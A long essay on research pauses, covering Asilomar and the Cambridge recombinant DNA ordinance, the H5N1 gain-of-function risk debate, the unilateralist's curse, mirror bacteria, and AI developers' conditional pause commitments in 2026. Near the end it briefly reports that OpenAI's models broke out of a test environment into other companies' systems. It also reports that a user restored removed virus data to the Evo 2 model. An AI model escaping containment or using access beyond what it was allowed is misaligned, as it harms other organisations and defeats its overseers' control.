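In June 1973, at a research conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described how his laboratory and Stanley Cohen's had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants who were still there voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking for a committee on the subject, and to publish the letter. In it they warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature".

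The academy turned to Berg, who wrote the second letter with ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The signers also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

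The signers gave no probability and admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The cost-loss rule helps explain why potential risk could be enough to justify a pause. The pause would only delay two kinds of experiment by some months, while the loss might be an epidemic, so even a very small p would justify it. But this reasoning would also justify stopping almost any research for which someone can imagine a catastrophe. The signers limited it by naming particular experiments and planning a meeting at which others could overrule them.

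### Asilomar

That meeting opened on February 24, 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, David Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. Most of the others were molecular biologists, and Berg had the final say on invitations. Baltimore, of MIT, warned the participants at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

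The scientists did not agree on the size of the risk. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked which of the people proposing the strictest rules had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to having too little. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions. Andrew Lewis, who worked on hybrid viruses at NIH, was alone in writing a minority report, which asked for more caution. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court after an accident, and Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next morning they voted on a statement that the organizers had written overnight. Only four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen.

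The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says most of the research should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
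| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, bacteria that grow poorly outside it |
| High | Giving a virulent human pathogen resistance to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

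Some experiments stayed off limits, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, work with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

Some made-up figures show how such a scale can gain support from people who disagree about the risk. Suppose basic precautions cost 1 unit and remove half the risk, a moderate-risk laboratory costs 10 and removes 90%, and a high-risk one costs 100 and removes 99%. If R is the expected loss without precautions (p × L), the total expected cost is 1 + 0.5R with basic precautions, 10 + 0.1R in the moderate-risk laboratory and 100 + 0.01R in the high-risk one. The moderate-risk laboratory has the lowest expected cost when R is between 22.5 and 1,000. Two biologists whose estimates differ fortyfold could therefore vote for the same laboratory, although they might never agree on a ban.

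Berg and colleagues expected the use of weakened bacteria, which the participants called biological containment, to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". This raised e, the share of the risk removed, and people could see it was worth doing without knowing p. They also wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as people learned more.

An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories the day after the meeting ended. The full NIH guidelines, issued on June 23, 1976, set four levels of physical containment (P1 to P4) and separate levels of biological containment. They bound institutions that took NIH money, but not private companies.

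### Cambridge decides for itself

On the day NIH released its guidelines, Cambridge held a public hearing on whether the research should take place there. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and had advertised a meeting about the construction in the classified section of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists objected, a Boston weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had often fought with the university, called the hearings. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Vellucci and his allies turned a question about national research policy into one about urban public health. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

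On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work, but the narrower version fits better with the review board's subsequent task of considering research at the P3 level. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

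James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board. Sullivan (1976) explained in a letter to the council that campaigners on either side would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable scientists who were still undecided. He named nine residents: the city's health commissioner, a former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer, a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. Not all of them were as neutral as Sullivan hoped, since Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People.

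Cambridge Day (2026), which counts only seven members, reports that none had done biological research and that they ran the board like a jury, meeting twice a week for four months. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The board wanted proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city. Nobody could have met that standard literally, because the scientists who testified would speak only of probabilities. But the board concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson in January 1977.

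The council voted 9–0 on February 7, 1977, to turn most of the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, whoever paid for the work. Laboratories had to train their staff, monitor workers for escaped organisms and report unusual illnesses. The ordinance required P3 experiments to use specially weakened organisms and banned any experiment that called for stricter containment. A new city committee reviewed proposals and inspected laboratories. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

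### The same uncertainty from two positions

At first the scientists could only ask the world's laboratories to pause, whereas Cambridge could close a laboratory within the city. A local ban would remove most of the risk to residents if the likeliest harm was an infection among laboratory workers and their neighbours. It would remove very little if the likeliest harm was an epidemic that could start anywhere, because biologists could do the work elsewhere, as some did. Harvard's researchers borrowed bench space at MIT and in New York while their own laboratory was unfinished. Walter Gilbert of Harvard later took important gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared that the city's rules would delay them.

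The scientists understood the techniques far better than the board did, though few of them were experts on infectious disease. The board started later, so it could read the finished federal guidelines and two years of argument. It could also ask the universities for their building plans and safety committee reports. Residents contributed local knowledge, such as Vellucci's boyhood memory of millions of dead fish in the Charles River, into which the sewers overflowed.

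The scientists and the city could each end their own pause by a vote, but neither could undo the escape of a dangerous organism. Delay was harder to reverse for an individual scientist than for the city, however, because a competitor who published first would keep the credit. David Baltimore wrote to MIT's provost, "We need to be cloning now," and complained that the ordinance forbade work that NIH allowed.

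The scientists at Asilomar answered mainly to colleagues and funders, who stood to lose from any delay, while the board answered to the council and, through it, to people who lived near the laboratories. The board wrote in its report that the universities' possible loss of grants and staff was "never an issue in the deliberations". It therefore left out part of C, which would make it stricter than a body that counted everything. Scientists with careers at stake had a reason to be more lenient. That may be why Cambridge went further than NIH, though it is perhaps more surprising that it went only a little further.

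### Why the pause held

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the 1974 moratorium as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. In the early 1970s, NIH had shared Lewis's hybrid viruses with outside researchers in the same community who signed an agreement about precautions, but Fredrickson notes that a number of them broke it. That agreement covered everyday conduct inside laboratories, which was hard for outsiders to see.

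Several conditions favored the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew one another. A small number matters a great deal when one defector can spoil a pause. If each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of complying, ten laboratories will all comply about 90% of the time, but 500 will do so less than 1% of the time. Boyer and Cohen, who were among those with the most to lose, also signed. Cohen had threatened to write a rival letter before Berg asked him to join.

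A few public bodies paid for most of the research, so they could have enforced the pause if persuasion failed. The French government's research funder wrote a similar moratorium into its grant reviews in the summer of 1974. The pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments, so most researchers had other work to do in the meantime. A biologist who cheated would have gained little, because claiming a discovery means publishing it, and publication would have exposed the cheating.

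There was also little money to be made yet. The Asilomar statement says that the techniques had found no practical application. Within about five years they had practical uses, and companies did not depend on NIH grants. The California biotechnology firm Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in a town next to Berkeley because it expected Berkeley to regulate them.

But commercial pressure did not turn every company against regulation. When Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge in 1980, it found that the city had accidentally repealed its 1977 ordinance and worked with officials on a new one. Scheffler shows that Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and feared sudden rule changes more than strict rules. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. A company can build a business under strict rules but not under a pause, so the 1974 agreement is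 a weak guide to whether AI companies will keep their promises to slow down.

### What the scientists left out

On the third day at Asilomar, participants received an open letter in which Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Krimsky later wrote that the organizers should have sought out specialists in infectious disease and groups concerned with the environment and workers' health. Some evidence suggests that keeping the public out was part of the conference's purpose. *Trust in Science*, a paper about a proposed ban on editing human embryos, quotes Berg's later admission that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

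Critics also object to the choice of questions the conference considered. The programme included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but the lawyers who led it talked mostly about regulation and liability. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). According to Inf'OGM (2025), Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who took part, complained in the year of the conference that it had not explicitly considered the wider social or ethical implications, including the eventual genetic engineering of humans.

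The organizers also left out biological weapons, which many people thought an international treaty had largely dealt with. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" deliberate misuse. This omission affected the choice of precautions, because using a weakened strain of *E. coli* protects well against a spill but gives no protection against someone who deliberately chooses a stronger strain.

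The organizers argued that a small, expert meeting allowed a franker discussion of the risks. Krimsky himself concedes that a more open process might have lost control of the issues. A conference that also had to settle the ethics of changing human genes would probably not have agreed on laboratory rules in three and a half days. The Cambridge board included lay members and held months of hearings, but it too decided that the "philosophical issues" were outside its job.

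### How the rules loosened

At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague had already presented evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. Participants at a 1977 conference dismissed the fear that this strain could easily become a dangerous pathogen, and NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, call the original fears "greatly overstated" but the episode a "remarkable success story", citing products such as human insulin. They add that NIH has tightened its guidelines in some areas and loosened them in others. Cambridge still requires compliance with the NIH guidelines, including any amendments, according to the city's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022).

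Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research in fifty years. That record shows neither that the pause was a mistake nor that containment prevented a disaster. A precaution that sacrifices little can be right even if a poorly understood danger turns out to be small. The best evidence for the Asilomar approach is that the rules loosened within four years, as the scientists who devised it had said they should. Critics of precautionary rules often doubt that such rules will be loosened.

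### The anniversary meeting of 2025

In February 2025, Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute held a meeting at Asilomar to mark the anniversary of the 1975 conference. Its subjects included biological weapons, the release of engineered organisms into the environment, and AI. Participants spent three months drafting 27 "entreaties", according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released*, and the organizers did not try to produce a single statement as in 1975. Each entreaty needed support from only a tenth of attendees, or about 30 people, so none can be taken as the view of the whole meeting. Participants reached no common verdict on the 1975 model.

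One entreaty from the 2025 Asilomar meeting condemns biological weapons, a subject left out in 1975. Civil society groups also repeated the old complaint about participation, publishing an open statement during the meeting that challenged its democratic legitimacy. The statement appeared in GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025), under a headline that scientists "must not be allowed to self-regulate".

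The entreaty on AI comes closest to the 1975 scheme. It suggests grading access to data for biological AI models by risk, as laboratories grade containment, and improving the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It warns that graded access would not be enough by itself. Participants had discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers had excluded sequences from viruses known to infect humans. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the virus data back and posted the altered model online. The biologists of 1975 could rely on the people running laboratories to maintain containment, but Evo 2's developers could not control the copies they had released.

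## Influenza and mirror bacteria: when one laboratory can act for everyone

By 2011 two teams of virologists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, and they wanted to publish the results. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. If a version that spread easily between people escaped from a laboratory, it could start a pandemic, so each team was taking a risk on behalf of everyone else. Scientists and governments argued for years about how large the risk was and who should decide whether to take it. In 2024 another group of biologists tried to prevent the creation of a different organism, the mirror bacterium, before anyone was able to make one.

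### Two experiments and two pauses

Ron Fouchier led one of the teams, at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. According to *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates*, both teams were looking for genetic changes that let the virus spread between mammals, so that health officials could watch for them in nature. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises NIH, asked the teams to hold back their papers while it considered whether the details would help someone build a weapon.

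Early in 2012 an international group of flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. The pause lasted about a year, and journals published both papers during it. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts that Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute, objected that the flu researchers had ended the pause themselves and that funders and governments had no part in the decision. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) noted that 22 virologists wanted to do similar experiments with H7N9, another deadly bird flu, and that no international rules existed for deciding whether they should.

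In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding to pause such work voluntarily. The pause affected 18 of more than 250 NIH projects on these viruses. It lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services published a framework for reviewing such proposals one at a time. In January 2019 news broke that the department had approved new experiments without telling the public, according to *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*.

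### Two estimates, 40 million times apart

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. It uses official US records of laboratories that handled dangerous pathogens. Four workers in high-containment laboratories caught infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2% chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic nobody could control. Multiplying these figures gives roughly a 0.01% to 0.1% chance that one laboratory, working on a transmissible and virulent flu virus for one year, causes a pandemic.

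Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. In a population of 7 billion, that would mean 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. They published a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from their inputs. Allowing for the chance that no pandemic occurs, they expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

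In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* with a calculation for his own laboratory. He expected a worker there to catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is about 40 million times lower than theirs, and seven assumptions account for the whole difference.

| Fouchier's assumption, for a laboratory with ten workers | How much it lowers the risk |
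|---|---|
| The starting rate is below 0.014% a year, because none of the recorded infections involved a virus | 14 times |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs prevent nine in ten infections | 10 times |
| Vaccination prevents 65% of the rest | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure prevent 80% of the rest | 5 times |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds far less virus | 100 times |
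| Quarantine keeps an exposed worker away from nearly everyone | 100 times |
| The altered virus spreads less well than pandemic flu | 2 times |

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed nearly all of these. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of an event that has not happened in N laboratory-years could still be as high as 3/N. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be as high as 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% they had used. They called the tenfold reduction for containment and the hundredfold reduction for quarantine arbitrary, and Fouchier had written that nobody had exact figures for how well each precaution worked. They estimated from clinical data that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker at most five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times.

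Their most damaging objection was that the precautions work only if the accident happens in the laboratory that has them, and mostly only if someone notices it. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly thought it was harmless or free of a dangerous contaminant. Even the best cabinets and training in the sending laboratory do not protect workers who receive the material elsewhere.

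This objection matters so much because Fouchier multiplied the effects of the precautions together. Together, the five in the table cut the risk by a factor of about 1.4 million. If just one infection in 100 bypassed all five, they would cut the risk by a factor of only about 100, and his 33 billion years would shrink to a little over 2 million, with his other assumptions unchanged. If the starting rate were also 0.15%, the figure would be about 230,000 years. One in 100 is a made-up number, but it shows how little the individual precautions matter once some accidents can bypass them all. It also suggests that a very careful laboratory could be much safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby's average but still far less safe than Fouchier claimed.

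The last assumption in the table creates a different problem for Fouchier. He had described the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but later argued that it had adapted to ferrets, the animals used in the experiments, and would probably spread less well in people. That would make the experiments safer, but it would also weaken the reason for doing them, which was to learn which wild viruses might start a human pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave an example in which only a quarter of the viruses made this way were dangerous to people. The risk would fall to a quarter, but at least three out of four warnings based on the results would be false alarms.

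NIH also commissioned an estimate from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the firm put the chance that an accident in such research anywhere in the United States would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. That range covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, though one far closer to theirs than to Fouchier's. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for basic research on laboratory safety. Better accident data would cost very little compared with a pandemic and could have replaced several of the guesses in the table.

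### What each of them was deciding

Lipsitch and Inglesby submitted their article to advise the biosecurity board on whether the government should fund a whole class of experiments. At their rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 10% chance of causing a pandemic. They asked for an independent risk assessment before the work resumed, not a permanent end to everything the pause covered.

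Fouchier wanted to restart research in a building whose precautions he knew in detail, and he said other laboratories should restart only if their precautions were comparable. He declared that he worked in the field, had European and American funding for it and held a related patent. An estimate for one of the safest laboratories should be lower than an average over many, but not 40 million times lower. A funder can rely on the lower figure only if it can check every laboratory it funds. Outsiders often could not find out who was doing the work. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that a country usually learned of such experiments in other countries when a journal published them.

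Each side's risk estimate also determined how much benefit the research had to bring to be justified. Natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, and Fouchier argued that studying transmission could help to prevent the next one. At his risk estimate, almost any benefit would be enough. At the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, one laboratory would cause a pandemic every thousand years, so a thousand laboratory-years of work would have to prevent at least one equally bad pandemic to break even. They doubted that it would, since nobody had ever identified a pandemic strain in advance. They also argued that the same money could pay for safer flu research, so the dangerous experiments should be credited only with the benefit they brought beyond what the safer research would.

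### The most optimistic group decides

If one laboratory can go ahead on its own estimate, it does not help much that others have made better ones. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, gave this problem its name. Suppose that a project is in fact harmful and that ten groups could carry it out. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

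1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

With 50 such groups it is 92%. The harm happens because the decision falls to whichever group made the largest error in the project's favour, even though nobody in the example is selfish or unusually careless. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who reportedly thought that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

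The 40% figure depends on the groups' errors being independent, but virologists read the same papers and can make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always erred together, the chance that any would proceed would be 5%, the same as for a single group. But if hopes of being first to publish doubled each group's chance of misjudging the danger to 10%, and errors were independent, the chance that at least one would proceed would rise to 65%.

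Bostrom and colleagues suggest that groups share their evidence before anyone acts, as the biologists did at Asilomar. If that is impossible, or they still disagree, a group that favours the project can ask what it would conclude if it turned out to be the most optimistic group. In one of their models, a typical error in estimating the project's value has a size of 1. If only one group can act, it should proceed whenever its estimate is above zero. With two groups, each should proceed only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

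The groups can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. If the ten groups in the example held a majority vote, the chance of wrongly approving the harmful project would be less than 1 in 300,000, provided their errors were independent. National laws can settle the decision within a country, but whether the project goes ahead anywhere then depends on the most permissive country. Funders can sometimes influence research abroad. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that both of the 2011 studies were subcontracts under one NIH award. This gave an American agency a say over an experiment in Rotterdam.

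#### When everyone has a veto

Rules that hinder harmful projects also hinder useful ones. Suppose the project is instead beneficial, any of the ten groups can block it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one group blocks it is again about 40%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and give the example of a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A majority vote avoids both errors better than letting any one group proceed or any one group block the project.

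They also admit that history poses a problem for their principle, which seems to imply that Galileo should have deferred to the Church. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses that admission to argue that people who act without general consent have mostly done good. The argument strongly supports letting scientists publish unpopular theories, which others can later refute. It is much weaker when applied to a virus that nobody could recall, because a long run of useful discoveries might not make up for one pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people.

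### From case-by-case review to a funding ban

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, work that makes a pathogen more dangerous. The Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

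On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier review rules with a ban on funding such research. The ban applies if the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Projects that might fall under the ban must go to a new federal review body. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and the earlier suspensions were to continue until the guidance and the review body were in place.

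The policy gives no probability above which a risk counts as substantial. Lipsitch and Fouchier could apply it in good faith to the same flu experiment and disagree about whether the experiment "could" cause serious harm. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy might prove too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said it would discourage all research on infectious disease. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, a microbiologists' society, warned that stopping some of this research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

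Reviewers at a project's own institution, the federal review body and the funding agency can now each stop a useful project. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so, about 14% of useful projects will be stopped. A harmful project can still go ahead in a laboratory that takes no federal money. The policy encourages such laboratories to adopt similar checks, but states that stopping all this research would require new legislation. The ban therefore reduces the number of groups that might proceed, but the unilateralist's curse still applies to the rest.

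### A warning before anyone could build it

A footnote extends the ban to the "creation of mirror organisms", which do not exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

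In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They explained that immune systems recognize bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly or not at all to mirror-image molecules. The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably fail to control mirror bacteria too, which might then spread like an invasive species. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

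The signers gave no probability for this. Some had regarded making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Inglesby signed the warning, which covered deliberate misuse. So did George Church, the geneticist who complained that the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s had ignored such misuse. The signers rejected the idea of a mirror bacterium designed to survive only in the laboratory, because others could probably remove its safeguards once it existed.

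They recommended that funders refuse to support any attempt to make mirror bacteria, and that governments consider laws against it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. But they asked for no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years.

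According to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, the signers invited others to challenge their analysis and planned meetings for 2025, with hosts including the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. That year John Glass, a synthetic biologist who had signed the warning, told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone" agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea. Ireland (2026) quotes Glass in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than it sounds.

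One difficulty is deciding what to ban. Banning only the finished organism would leave people free to make nearly all of its parts, while banning mirror proteins would stop drug research that poses no such danger. The signers drew the line at the complete set of parts, but the American policy names only the organism. Scientists also disagreed about whether to impose a ban yet. No government had passed a law against mirror life when Huxiu reported on the dispute in September 2026. Two months later, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported that it might now be possible to detect mirror life. The signers had asked for research on detection in case prevention failed.

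### Why the early stop cost less

When the US government paused flu research in 2014, some scientists who accepted that the experiments were dangerous still opposed the pause, partly because it would hurt laboratories and careers. Lipsitch and Inglesby could reply that these scientists remained free to do other flu research, but the pause still disrupted their work. Stopping mirror bacteria in 2024 was less disruptive because only a few researchers had to give up a distant goal, and most of the benefits they hoped for were available in other ways. Under the cost-loss rule, a much lower probability of an equally bad disaster was therefore enough to justify stopping.

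Stopping early can also remove more of the risk. The H5N1 results had already been published by 2014, so a funding pause could not withdraw them. Nobody yet has instructions for making a mirror bacterium, and funders or suppliers could refuse to help with any of the difficult steps that remain. Few groups could attempt it today. If two could, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would try would be just under 10%. That chance will grow as the technology gets cheaper and more groups become able to try.

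An early stop is also easier to reverse than a later one. The signers said they would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Scientists can look for some of that evidence without making the organism, by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules. If the results are reassuring, the field will have lost some time, whereas a laboratory that closes halfway through a project also loses trained staff and unfinished work.

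The drawback of deciding early is that people know least then. The signers' view that mirror bacteria would bring few benefits is a forecast, as is their fear of an ecological disaster, and someone in 1970 might have expected few benefits from recombinant DNA. As with the 1974 pause, a disaster that nobody can rule out is not enough reason by itself to stop research. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger because it rests on specific biological reasons, and because those reasons convinced people who had wanted to make the bacteria.

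They have had little temptation to break their agreement so far, because nobody sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria. AI companies that made a similar agreement would have to give up business in a market where they already compete. If a company one day finds that mirror bacteria are the cheapest way to make a valuable drug, a voluntary promise not to create them will be much harder to keep.

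## AI companies, 2026: conditional promises to slow down

In 2026 the leaders of several frontier AI developers said that AI might have to advance more slowly to be safe, yet none of their companies stopped for long. Their main reason was that if one company stops and its rivals carry on, the total risk may barely change, while the company that stopped loses revenue, staff and influence. This reason would apply at almost any p(doom). In the cost-loss rule, a lone pause has a high C and an e close to zero. A joint pause could have a much larger e, so the companies began to make promises to slow down that depended on what their rivals did.

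### Anthropic gives up its pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a promise that did not depend on what rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

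Anthropic dropped the commitment on February 24, 2026. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of the safeguards. It said that probably no company could meet the most demanding security standard without help from national security agencies.

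Another of Anthropic's reasons was that tests had not shown clearly when a model crossed a danger threshold, though the company had expected them to. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It added safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other companies to do the same.

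Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues against pausing alone. If a careful company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. It has replaced its old promise with three that depend on competitors.

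| What Anthropic must have good evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic has one or is about to | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
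| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying |

"Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that AI is doubling the pace of AI progress.

The table has no row for a close race in which one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous case. The first promise may seldom apply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A single reckless company is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but this leaves the decision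 entirely to Anthropic.

### From a call for brakes to a 14-day wait

On June 4, Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let companies and governments slow or pause frontier development together. It again rejected a pause by one company because it thought this would only change who leads the field. Several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Quartz quotes Anthropic on why checking is hard: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". A developer that secretly continued could also take the lead.

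In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. So a company can pause alone, at least briefly, when the danger comes from its own models and pausing removes it.

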